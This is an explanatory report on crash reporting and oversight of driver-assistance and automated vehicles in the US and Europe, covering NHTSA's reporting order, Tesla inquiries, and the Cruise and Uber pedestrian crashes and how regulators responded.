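NHTSA publishes most of the crash reports it receives, so outsiders can see more of this process in the United States than in Europe. Its Standing General Order, in force since 2021, covered 106 named carmakers, developers and operators in May 2026. They must report a crash on a public road if it meets a threshold and their system was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) sets out the current thresholds, which took effect on 16 June 2025.

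| What happened | Driver assistance (Level 2) | Automated driving system (ADS) |
|---|---|---|
| Death, journey to hospital for treatment, airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist struck | Within five days | Within five days |
| A vehicle towed away, with none of the above | No report | Within five days |
| Property damage likely to exceed $1,000 | No report | By the 15th of the next month |
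| Less damage, but the car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | No report | By the 15th of the next month |
| Important new information about a reported crash | By the 15th of the next month | By the 15th of the next month |

The five days start when the company receives "notice" of the crash. A news story or a customer's complaint counts, even if nobody has verified it.

Before the 2025 amendment, companies had one day to report the most serious crashes and ten days to update their reports. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* (2026) explains that companies had to keep staff available on weekends to meet the one-day deadline, while the agency often didn't follow up for several days. The amendment also ended monthly reports from companies with nothing to report and most duplicate reports of the same crash.

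Companies also no longer report minor damage to an automated car when another vehicle bumps into it, which is probably a small loss. But they no longer report a Level 2 crash solely because a vehicle needed towing, either. A car that steers itself into a ditch may need a tow without its airbags deploying, and a defect investigator would want to know about it. A fall in Level 2 reports after June 2025 therefore wouldn't show that the systems had become safer.

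In May 2026 NHTSA asked the White House budget office to let it collect the reports for another three years, with no further changes to the order. NHTSA also plans to turn the order into a regulation.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026) wants NHTSA to stop requiring crash reports for cars with Level 2 driver assistance. It says carmakers have to check every crash they hear about to see whether it must be reported, and that this work grows as more cars have the technology. It thinks NHTSA could rely instead on owners' complaints and existing "early warning" reports. But the early warning reports arrive quarterly and don't identify cars with driver assistance. NHTSA kept the requirement because Level 2 reports had already informed many investigations.

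The Alliance also proposed shortening the 30-second window to five seconds. NHTSA refused, because control may pass between the car and the driver shortly before a crash, and drivers may be confused about whether they or the car is driving.

### Why the number of reports misleads

Ford learned of the San Antonio crash nearly two weeks later, from a post on an online forum. It learned of the Philadelphia crash after 32 days, when NTSB investigators contacted it. The car in Philadelphia had started an emergency call about two seconds after the impact, but the data Ford received from the emergency call system did not show whether BlueCruise was on.

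Tesla receives much more information from its cars than other carmakers do from theirs. Between July 2021 and December 2025, Tesla submitted 2,439 Level 2 reports, about 85% of the total. Ford submitted 35, and nine carmakers submitted fewer than ten each. Yet more than half of the 2023 models from a group of major carmakers excluding Tesla had Level 2 capability.

Tesla learned of 83% of its reported crashes through telematics, the data that cars transmit to their manufacturer. If crashes learned of this way are excluded for every company, the NTSB's percentages imply that roughly 415 reports remain from Tesla and 325 from all other companies, which lowers Tesla's share from 85% to 56%. This probably overcorrects, since Tesla would have heard about some of the crashes anyway, but it shows how much the comparison depends on each company's ability to detect crashes.

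The NTSB concluded that the database probably omits some Level 2 crashes. It recommended that NHTSA require new cars with Level 2 capability to notify their manufacturer automatically of any crash that meets the reporting thresholds.

Consumer Reports proposed that companies technically able to receive crash data should be required to look for reportable crashes. Under the current order, a company can keep its count low by not looking for them. But a company with good telematics may still report crashes late. In 2025, NHTSA opened a separate inquiry into Tesla's crash reporting after many reports arrived months late.

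The order doesn't require companies to report distance driven. Suppose one company detects all its crashes and reports 100 over a billion miles, while another detects a fifth of its crashes and reports 20 over 100 million miles. Both had 100 crashes, so the second company's crash rate is ten times as high, even though it reported a fifth as many.

NHTSA says the reports are an early warning of defects and are not meant for comparing companies. It can ask for mileage when it investigates. This approach is reasonable for spotting obvious faults, which a single crash can reveal. But if reports double in a year, NHTSA can't tell from them whether the system got worse or people used it twice as much. In 2017 the NTSB recommended that companies report miles driven with automation engaged. It closed that recommendation in 2026, judging the response unacceptable, and did not repeat the request in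 its six new recommendations.

Outsiders see even less of the crash reports than NHTSA does. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, a company can ask to keep three parts of a report confidential: the system version, whether the car was inside its operational design domain, and the description of the crash. Researchers would most need these parts to work out whether a particular version had a fault.

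### The crash in Katy

On the evening of 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 continued straight at the end of a residential street in Katy, Texas, and crashed into a house, killing a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver told police that the self-driving software was on (Condon, 2026, *Runaway Tesla that crashed into a grandmother's living room*). He also said he had passed out, according to The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home*.

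NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), a preliminary report, confirms that the driver had engaged FSD Supervised. But data from the car indicated that he then overrode it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The car was doing more than 70 mph in a 30 mph zone when it crashed. The authorities had arrested him on a manslaughter charge before the report came out, according to ABC News' *Texas man charged with manslaughter in Tesla crash that killed a woman* (2026).

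Without a recording, investigators would have had little more than the driver's account and a video of a speeding car. The data make it much less likely that the software chose to accelerate, but they can't show whether he pressed the pedal deliberately, by mistake or after losing consciousness. A recorder stores what the pedal's sensors reported, so investigators also have to check that the sensors worked.

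The data also do not establish whether the car should have allowed full acceleration towards a house. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, so The Next Web overstates the agency's findings when it says that the NTSB blamed the driver and cleared the software.

A crash belongs in NHTSA's Level 2 database if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash, even if the system was off at impact. Crashes are listed because they met the reporting rules, regardless of fault.

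Recorded data can also be evidence against the system. In Buena Vista, New Jersey, a Model 3 ran a stop sign and killed an 82-year-old man. Tesla's own data confirmed that driver assistance was engaged (Lambert, 2026, *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man*).

### What cars have to record

Investigators can't count on having such data. In San Antonio, the Ford's BlueCruise module failed to record the crash, and the NTSB never established why. In Philadelphia, the module saved only the last two seconds before impact, with very low-resolution images from the front camera. Without Ford's help reading the data from both cars, neither the investigators nor the local police could have told whether BlueCruise was on.

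American rules for event data recorders, which store data from just before and during a crash, don't require carmakers to record whether driver assistance was engaged. In December 2024 NHTSA increased the required pre-crash recording from 5 seconds to 20, and the sampling rate from two samples a second to ten. It also planned to consider adding data on automation, but abandoned that plan in 2025.

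The NTSB now recommends that new cars with Level 2 capability record when the system was available and engaged, when it would not switch on, what alerts it gave and what faults it had. The reporting order requires companies to determine whether the system was on 30 seconds before the crash, and a 20-second recording would still be too short to show this.

Europe is ahead in requiring data recorders. Since July 2024, all new passenger cars in the EU have needed recorders that capture the state of their safety and accident-avoidance systems. The NTSB notes that this requirement effectively covers Level 2 functions.

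UN rules require another kind of recorder for automated driving, which logs whether the driver or the system was driving. Under Regulation 157, the recorder makes a time-stamped entry whenever the system switches on or off, issues a request for the driver to take over, starts an emergency manoeuvre or detects a severe failure. Regulation 185 extends this kind of recorder to automated driving systems in general. If a car crashed after its driver ignored a takeover request, the log would show when the system issued the request, and the event data recorder would show whether the driver braked.

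### In-service reporting under UN rules

Regulation 185 also requires the manufacturer to monitor its cars in use, check whether the safety case still holds, and report to the approval authority. To get approval, the manufacturer must show how it will do this. An authority should therefore refuse a company that has no system of its own for learning about fatal crashes involving its cars.

The rules for driver assistance are weaker. Under the version of Regulation 171 that the Alliance quotes, the manufacturer must notify the authority "as soon as practical" after becoming aware of any safety-critical occurrence, if the system was on in the five seconds before it. The rule sets no fixed deadline and, like the American order, depends on the manufacturer finding out, so Ford could have waited for the forum post and still complied.

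European reports, such as the monthly ones Tesla sends to RDW, go to the authority, which does not have to publish them. The American database is incomplete, but anyone can download it and look for patterns that NHTSA has missed.

### From complaints to a remedy

On 7 October 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry into Teslas that broke traffic laws while using the company's Full Self-Driving software. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) puts the number of vehicles covered at 2,882,566. Owners' complaints, crash reports under the Standing General Order and news stories prompted the inquiry. NHTSA's *Opening Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2025) lists 44 of the complaints. In some of the 58 incidents under review, cars ran red lights or crossed into opposing lanes. More than a dozen incidents led to crashes or fires, and nearly two dozen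 people were injured.

This was a preliminary evaluation, the stage at which NHTSA gathers information and decides whether there may be a defect. In December the agency sent Tesla a list of questions to assess how well the software detects and responds to traffic signals, signs and lane markings (NHTSA, *Information Request ID PE25012-01*, 2025).

Tesla had until 19 January 2026 to answer, but a week before the deadline it asked for more time on some questions. Its keyword searches had returned many irrelevant records, and employees still had to read 8,313 records, according to NHTSA (2026). The agency extended the deadline to 23 February. Tesla itself was searching its files and deciding which incidents looked like traffic violations. NHTSA could check the results against complaints and crash reports, but a violation that led to neither a complaint nor a crash might appear only in Tesla's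 files.

By April, NHTSA and Tesla had held a series of meetings about the problem, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026). Condon's July account mentions no recall or other outcome, so the inquiry apparently remained unresolved nine months after it began.

The next stage would be an engineering analysis, which often precedes a recall. Another Tesla inquiry, which covers about 3.2 million vehicles and concerns crashes in fog, glare and other poor visibility, began in October 2024 and reached this stage in March 2026. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in which the software failed to recognise that its view was degraded, or warned the driver too late. In each of these crashes, the software also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it, according to NHTSA (2026). The agency planned to examine six more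 incidents that it identified by their Standing General Order report numbers, so the reports do help it find cases.

NHTSA began investigating Autopilot, Tesla's older Level 2 system, in August 2021, after Teslas hit stationary emergency vehicles. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about 2 million cars and sent them a software update with more prominent alerts and additional checks on the driver. NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024 but opened another into whether the remedy was adequate, because updated cars had continued to crash. Owners also had to opt in to some of the changes, and drivers could reverse them.

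To judge whether a recall fixed the problem, the regulator needs to know how many cars installed the update and whether the crashes it was meant to prevent became rarer.

### When software changes

An American manufacturer can change how its cars drive without asking NHTSA first. If a software update corrects a safety defect, the manufacturer must file a recall, even if the cars download the fix over the air.

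Under UN Regulation 156, a manufacturer needs an audited process for managing software updates. Before releasing an update, it has to determine whether the update affects anything that an authority has approved. If so, it has to go back to the authority, which may extend the existing approval or require a new one. A change to how the car overtakes would probably need the authority's review, but a new music app wouldn't.

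This process works best when engineers can say what a change affects. If a programmer lowers a speed limit written into the code, the authority can check that limit and the functions that use it. A manufacturer that retrains an end-to-end model can't identify everything the change affects, so it shouldn't call the result a minor update just because it intended to change only one behaviour.

If an update changes only how the car recognises objects, earlier evidence about the brakes still applies, but tests of recognition need repeating. A crash record is harder to apply to the new version because it reflects everything the old version did.

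If 100,000 cars each drive 600 miles a month with the system, they cover 60 million miles a month. By the rule of three, they would need about four and a half months without a death to show that their death rate is no higher than the American average. If the software changes every month, no version will drive enough miles to show this, so the manufacturer has to combine evidence from several versions and explain why none of the changes made the car more dangerous.

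A manufacturer can support its argument that a software update is safe by running the old and new versions through the same tests. Suppose the old version fails 40 of 10,000 simulated scenarios and the new one fails 30. The update may have fixed 22 failures and introduced 12 new ones. An assessor who sees only the totals would see an improvement and miss the 12 new failures, which deserve the most attention and might include a scenario where a child crosses the road.

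The manufacturer can also release the update to 1% of its cars first. In a month, those 1,000 cars would drive 600,000 miles, enough to give a 95% chance of seeing a fault that occurs once every 200,000 miles. A fault that occurs once every 10 million miles would probably not appear, so monitoring has to continue after the full release.

### Learning on public roads

Magnus Eriksson's objection that European rules make the public part of an experiment applies directly to this kind of learning.

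RAND's argument about the harm of waiting supports continuing to learn about the cars' safety after approval, as does the fact that testing cannot find every rare fault beforehand. Medicines regulators accept the same limitation and monitor approved drugs for side effects too rare to appear in trials.

But pedestrians can't choose which cars they meet, as patients can decline a medicine. Medical trials also often have an independent committee that sees the results and can recommend stopping. Eriksson's objection is therefore most persuasive when the manufacturer controls the data and the authority takes years to act.

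The harm a fault causes depends on the size of the fleet and how long the fix takes. Suppose an update introduces a fault that kills someone once every 50 million miles. The fleet of 100,000 cars would have about one such death a month. If the fix took 28 months, as the Autopilot recall did, about 34 people would die. With 1,000 cars, the expected number of deaths over the same period would be about 0.3.

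Probably nobody would die before the manufacturer fixed the fault. A fault that obvious would presumably get faster treatment, but a less obvious one might not.

An authority can answer much of Eriksson's objection by limiting the fleet until it has seen how quickly the manufacturer finds and fixes faults. It should also decide in advance what would make it suspend the system, and publish enough data for others to check its judgement.

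In the first ten weeks after the Dutch approval, Teslas drove roughly 10 million km a month with the system. At that rate, a new fault that caused a serious crash once every 2 million km would cause about five between Tesla's monthly reports. RDW therefore needs immediate notice of each serious crash as well as the monthly reports.

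## The Cruise crash and what regulators changed afterwards

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise taxi ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise, which General Motors (GM) controlled, had been charging for driverless rides in the city since June 2022. Within a month of the crash, it lost its California driverless permits and stopped driverless operations across the United States, partly because of what it had failed to tell regulators.

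Most of the detail comes from two investigations that Cruise (2024) commissioned and filed with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC). The engineering firm Exponent reconstructed the crash, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what Cruise knew and whom it told.

### From the Nissan's impact to the final stop

The Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light. When it turned green, both crossed Market Street. A woman had walked into the far crosswalk against the pedestrian signal. She passed through the Cruise car's lane and paused in the Nissan's. The Nissan hit her at about 21.7 mph without braking, and its driver later fled.

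| Time relative to the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 2.9 seconds before | The Nissan hits the pedestrian; the Cruise car is doing 17.6 mph |
| 0.78 seconds before | She lands in the Cruise car's lane |
| 0.25 seconds before | The Cruise car starts to brake and steer right, from 19.1 mph |
| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 seconds after | It stops |
| 1.83 seconds after | It starts moving again, and reaches 7.7 mph |
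| 8.8 seconds after | It stops for good |

Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver probably could not have avoided hitting her. People typically take two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, and the car would then have needed another 1.1 to 1.2 seconds to stop. Only 2.9 seconds were available.

This calculation is slightly too pessimistic, because a car that is braking takes longer to reach the point of impact. Exponent calculated that the Cruise car would have stopped short of her if it had begun braking 0.78 seconds before the impact. A driver who responded within about 2.1 seconds of the Nissan's collision would therefore have missed her, though most drivers would have been slower.

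Software can respond much faster than that. Exponent wrote that the second collision "may not have been avoidable" even if the car had reacted to the first, but its figures are based on the software taking those same 2.1 seconds to start braking. The car tracked the pedestrian and the Nissan accurately and predicted paths for them that were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for that possible collision when planning its own path. It sped up slightly after the Nissan hit her.

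Exponent counts this lack of anticipation as a contributing factor. An assessor applying the careful-driver standard should also ask whether a careful driver would have slowed down earlier, after seeing a person standing in the next lane in front of a moving car.

### Why the car moved again

After a collision, Cruise's software estimated which side of the car had been hit and how severe the impact was, then chose a response. In this case, several errors led it to choose the wrong one:

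1. The software's tracking of the pedestrian became intermittent after the Nissan hit her. It last identified her correctly 0.3 seconds before the Cruise car's own impact.
2. Just before that impact, the car's laser sensors could see only one raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The software placed her beside the car and recorded a side collision.
3. For a side collision, the software ordered an "outermost lane stop", which takes the car out of traffic. For a frontal one, it would have ordered an emergency stop.
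4. The car was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed there, but its map mislabelled the edge of the lane, so the software looked for somewhere else to stop.

Federal prosecutors later gave a simpler explanation in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California). They said the car moved because it did not detect a pedestrian underneath it. Exponent's account is more useful to an engineer. The software needed the pedestrian's location to avoid the second movement. Failing to identify her as a person was not the cause, because the software treated anything it hit that was not a vehicle as a pedestrian.

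The software also failed to recognize this while the car was dragging her, even though her feet and lower legs were visible to a left-side camera the whole time. It briefly detected them but did not track them. The car stopped only because its left rear wheel was turning at a different rate from the others, which the software treated as a fault. According to Quinn Emanuel, Kyle Vogt, Cruise's chief executive, said the cars could otherwise look for a safe place to pull over for up to 100 feet or a full block.

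Pulling over after a minor bump is sensible because a car that stays in a traffic lane may cause another crash. But it is safe only if nobody is under the car, so the software needs evidence that the space is clear before moving the car. The first stop lasted less than a tenth of a second, too short for Cruise's remote staff to look, and they intervened only after the final stop. Exponent thought an attentive human driver would have known the car had hit something and would have checked before driving on.

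Cruise recalled its software on 2 November. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covers 950 units and identifies the collision detection subsystem as the defective part. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report*, the software could make a car pull over when it should have stayed still, which could increase the risk of injury. Cruise said that with the update, the car would have remained stationary on 2 October.

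Without the update, Cruise expected its cars to have another crash of this kind, which could cause serious injury, once every 10 million to 100 million miles on average, according to Fox Business' *Cruise recalling 950 driverless cars after pedestrian crash*. At that rate, 950 cars each driving 100 miles a day would have one such crash every three and a half months to three years, and 100,000 cars would have one every one to ten days.

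Vogt had called the crash an "edge case". The day after the crash, Cruise's engineers and safety staff asked whether the company should ground the fleet until it had a fix. Vogt and the chief operating officer decided that the data did not justify grounding it, so cars with the same fault stayed on the road for another three weeks. They relied on the fleet's good overall record, which was no evidence that the cars would behave safely with a person underneath.

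### What Cruise told regulators and the press

The first news reports blamed the Cruise car and left out the Nissan. Cruise's leaders concentrated on correcting this. Shortly after midnight, the communications team drafted a statement for reporters that the car had come to "a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian".

At 3:45 a.m., Matt Wood, Cruise's director of systems integrity, posted a message about the car's second movement in a channel with 77 employees. He confirmed to a colleague that he believed the pedestrian was under the car during that movement. More than 100 people attended a 6 a.m. meeting where the movement was discussed. At 6:45, senior leadership considered correcting the company's public statement and decided not to. Staff kept telling reporters into the afternoon that the car had come to a "complete stop."

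Cruise met its regulators the same day. While preparing for the NHTSA meeting, its deputy general counsel called the dragging the "biggest issue candidly". Cruise planned to play a 45-second, nine-camera video that showed the dragging, and then wait for questions.

| Who | What happened on 3 October | When Cruise disclosed more |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | The video failed during the meeting, and nobody mentioned the dragging. Cruise sent the full video that afternoon, then filed a written report that left the dragging out | In writing on 3 November |
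| California DMV | Cruise showed a video but did not mention the dragging. The DMV says the footage ended at the first stop | Full video on 13 October |
| CPUC | Cruise did not mention the dragging by phone. Its employee says he offered the video; the CPUC's analyst denied this in a sworn statement | Full video on 19 October, with a written answer that mentioned pulling over but not dragging |
| City transport, police and fire officials | The full video played properly, and officials asked why the car had moved | At the same meeting |
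| Press | Cruise showed a shorter video without the second movement | In a blog post on 24 October |

The DMV learned of the second movement from another government agency. On 10 October the DMV asked Cruise for all nine camera views, from a minute before the collision until the police told Cruise's remote staff to disable the car. Three days later, Cruise showed the DMV a different compilation, which left out the low front cameras that showed the impact best. An official asked where the nine-camera view was, and Cruise uploaded the 45-second video that day.

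Cruise's written report to NHTSA should have been the easiest place to disclose the dragging, because the form requires "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". The paralegal who wrote the report said he did not know about the dragging. Company policy required the draft to be approved by the deputy general counsel who had identified the dragging as the biggest issue. According to Quinn Emanuel, nobody discussed whether to include it.

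The ten-day update repeated the omission. The paralegal had asked colleagues for any news about the incident, particularly the pedestrian's condition. One replied that there was none, meaning only news of her condition, but the paralegal thought the answer covered the whole incident. He then told NHTSA that there were no updates, and no lawyer checked the report. By then, Forbes had published a local politician's statement that the car had dragged the pedestrian.

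### Whether Cruise meant to mislead

Quinn Emanuel found that the evidence did not establish that Cruise's employees had intentionally misled regulators. The firm blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. It found it implausible that Cruise would hide the dragging from the DMV while sending NHTSA the full video on the same day and showing it to city officials, who could pass on what they saw.

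That is a reasonable argument against a plan to hide the crash from every regulator, but it does not explain why nobody spoke up when the video failed. Quinn Emanuel also found some evidence that two senior employees were relieved that the DMV had not noticed the dragging. Good intentions are hardest to argue in Cruise's dealings with the press, because senior leaders knew their account was incomplete and chose not to change it.

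The two sides still disagree about the DMV meeting. California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) says the department did not see the second movement. Quinn Emanuel thought Cruise had probably played, or tried to play, the full video, but connection problems might have kept the DMV from seeing the end. An examination of Wood's computer was inconclusive, and one Cruise employee at the meeting shared the DMV's recollection.

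The investigation also had limits. Quinn Emanuel interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors but no regulators. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, points out that Cruise and GM were both clients of the firm, which quoted Cruise's internal discussions at length but reported nothing about GM's.

In November 2024, ten months after Quinn Emanuel reported, Cruise admitted to a federal charge of providing a false record to NHTSA with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. The charge concerned Cruise's written report to NHTSA, not the failed video. Companies sometimes accept a charge to avoid a trial, so the admission does not show which employee intended what. Still, any citation of Quinn Emanuel's finding on intent should mention the admission, because intent was part of the charge.

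### Penalties and GM's withdrawal

| Date | Action | Amount or effect |
|---|---|---|
| 24 October 2023 | The DMV suspends Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing | Immediate, with no set end date |
| 2 November 2023 | Cruise files a recall | 950 units |
| 20 June 2024 | The CPUC approves a settlement | $112,500 |
| 26 September 2024 | NHTSA signs a consent order | $1.5 million |
| November 2024 | Cruise accepts a deferred prosecution agreement | $500,000 and three years of conditions |
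| 10 December 2024 | GM announces that it will stop funding robotaxis | End of the business |

The California DMV suspended Cruise's deployment permit because it had determined that the cars were not safe for public operation and because it considered that Cruise had misrepresented safety information by not disclosing the second movement. In a separate order suspending the driverless testing permit, the DMV said the omission hindered its ability to evaluate the cars. Cruise could still test with safety drivers.

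The second ground matters to other companies because the DMV treated silence about a known fact as misrepresentation, without first determining whether anyone had intended to deceive the agency.

The CPUC's penalty was $7,500 for each of the 15 days on which Cruise withheld information, according to Claims Journal (2024). This was the maximum allowed, and Cruise had first offered $75,000. The CPUC approved the penalty on 20 June, according to Chiem (2024) in *GM's Cruise To Pay Calif. $112K Fine Over Robotaxi Crash*.

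Fortune (2024) reported that NHTSA announced its penalty on 30 September. NHTSA's *Consent Order* asserts that Cruise knew about the dragging when it filed the one-day and ten-day reports. Cruise agreed to the order to resolve the matter.

The three financial penalties total about $2.1 million. SFist (2024) reported that Cruise paid the injured woman $8 million, nearly four times as much. Because GM backed Cruise, losing the permits was a much heavier sanction than the fines. By mid-December 2023, Vogt had resigned, and Cruise had dismissed nine executives and was laying off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

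GM said it withdrew because of the time and money needed to expand the service and because of growing competition. The crash had set Cruise back by more than a year while Waymo expanded, so it probably contributed to the decision, but GM did not give it as the reason.

### What changed in the rules

The clearest changes applied only to Cruise. Under the consent order, it had to report to NHTSA every 90 days on the number of cars and miles driven in each postcode, important software updates, and known traffic violations, including those the police had not cited. It also had to explain how it measured safety and which results would make it reduce its operations. NHTSA's general crash-reporting order does not require companies to report mileage, so these reports would have given the agency a much better basis for judging Cruise than it has for other companies.

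The reports came too late to be of much use. Three of the four kinds were first due on 25 December 2024, 90 days after the order took effect and about two weeks after GM's announcement.

The CPUC settlement likewise required Cruise to report on its California collisions. The prosecution agreement added a safety compliance programme and annual reports to the US Attorney's Office. These requirements resulted directly from the crash, but they do not apply to Waymo, Zoox or Tesla.

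The crash's influence on California's general rules is less certain. The DMV adopted new rules in April 2026, two and a half years after the crash, and dropped disengagement reports because they gave little insight into safety. Cruise and Waymo had already made that objection in 2020, so this change has a documented explanation unrelated to the crash.

The new reports on hard braking would be relevant to a similar crash, since the Cruise car's deceleration peaked at more than 1 g. But a report that covered only the braking would omit the slow movement afterwards, which Cruise left out. To be useful, an incident report has to cover everything until the car has come to its final stop and someone has checked around it.

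The DMV's main collision form also had a gap in 2023. Cruise understood it to apply only to cars with testing permits, and the car in this crash had a deployment permit, so Cruise concluded that it did not have to file the form. On that reading, a company had to file the form when a prototype crashed, but not when the car was already carrying paying passengers. An assessor should check that reporting duties continue after a company moves from testing to deployment.

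California has also sought penalties short of suspension. The DMV's April 2025 draft would have let it restrict a company's fleet size, routes or speeds. The Cruise suspension shows why a regulator might want such options, but the DMV already had a reason. In August 2023 it asked Cruise to halve its San Francisco fleet after a robotaxi collided with a fire engine, and Cruise agreed.

A separate problem is that a driverless car has no driver to ticket. A state law passed in 2024 lets police issue a notice to the manufacturer when the car breaks a traffic rule.

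Federal crash reporting rules were in place before the crash, and NHTSA's 2025 amendment made them less strict. The new five-day deadline for a first report would not have solved Cruise's problem, since Wood had told his colleagues about the second movement just over six hours after the crash. The amendment also removed the requirement for a separate ten-day update, so an omission from a first report could now go uncorrected for longer unless the regulator notices it.

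Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes it a crime to give false safety information or withhold it. The Cruise crash is a good argument for this rule but did not cause it. The government introduced the bill in November 2023, two weeks after the DMV suspended Cruise, but the Law Commissions, the official bodies that advise on law reform, had recommended such offences in January 2022.

### The Uber death in Tempe

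On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. It kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and discarded her previous path each time, so it could not predict where she was going.

A human operator was supposed to supervise the car but was looking at her phone. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and also criticised Uber's safety management and Arizona's oversight of testing. The operator later pleaded guilty to endangerment, but prosecutors decided not to charge Uber.

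In both crashes, the software lost track of a person it had already detected. In Tempe, the human responsible for catching the error received most of the legal blame. Nobody was at the wheel in San Francisco, and the criminal charge there was against Cruise, for its report to NHTSA rather than for how its car had driven.

The investigations differed too. The NTSB gave the public an independent account of the Tempe crash. According to SFist, San Francisco's transport agency asked the CPUC for an independent investigation of the Cruise crash, but the commission declined and relied on the one Cruise had paid Quinn Emanuel to do. The firm's report was detailed and often unflattering to Cruise, but a regulator can't count on the next company to publish something similar.

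### What an assessor can ask the next applicant

The DMV's conditions for reinstating Cruise's permits covered the company's conduct as well as its software. The DMV asked for a root cause analysis, the changes Cruise had made, and proof that Cruise had tested them. It also asked why Cruise had not shared complete and unedited data at first, what the company had changed so that it would do so in future, and what it had given NHTSA.

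**Behaviour after a collision.** Most tests end when the car hits something or avoids it. An assessor can continue the test with a dummy in front of, beside or under the car, partly hidden from the sensors. Some runs should include a map error like the one in San Francisco. The car should stay still until there is good evidence that nobody is trapped, or until a person has checked. A car that stays still can block an ambulance, so the assessor should also measure how quickly remote staff respond and whether they can see under the car.

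**Full data on demand.** A permit could include a request like the DMV's of 10 October in advance, specifying the cameras, the start and end times, and a deadline. Cruise could easily have met a one-day deadline, since its full video was ready by 2:14 a.m. on the night of the crash, though the company did not alert its staff until 6:28. The regulator should receive the original files, because a video shown on a shared screen can freeze and an edited one may omit important footage.

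A California Highway Patrol official told Cruise that it had an "affirmative duty" to disclose such facts. A permit can explicitly require a company to disclose them without being asked, and require a named engineer and a lawyer to sign each crash report. Quinn Emanuel recommended a similar arrangement to Cruise.

An assessor can check whether a company reports candidly before a serious crash happens, by choosing a few minor incidents and comparing the company's internal messages and logs with what it reported. This might have revealed a problem at Cruise. When Cruise reviewed its past reports for NHTSA, it had to add required details to four other reports, all about low-speed crashes without severe injuries. Judging by their serial numbers, Cruise had filed all four before its report on the 2 October crash.
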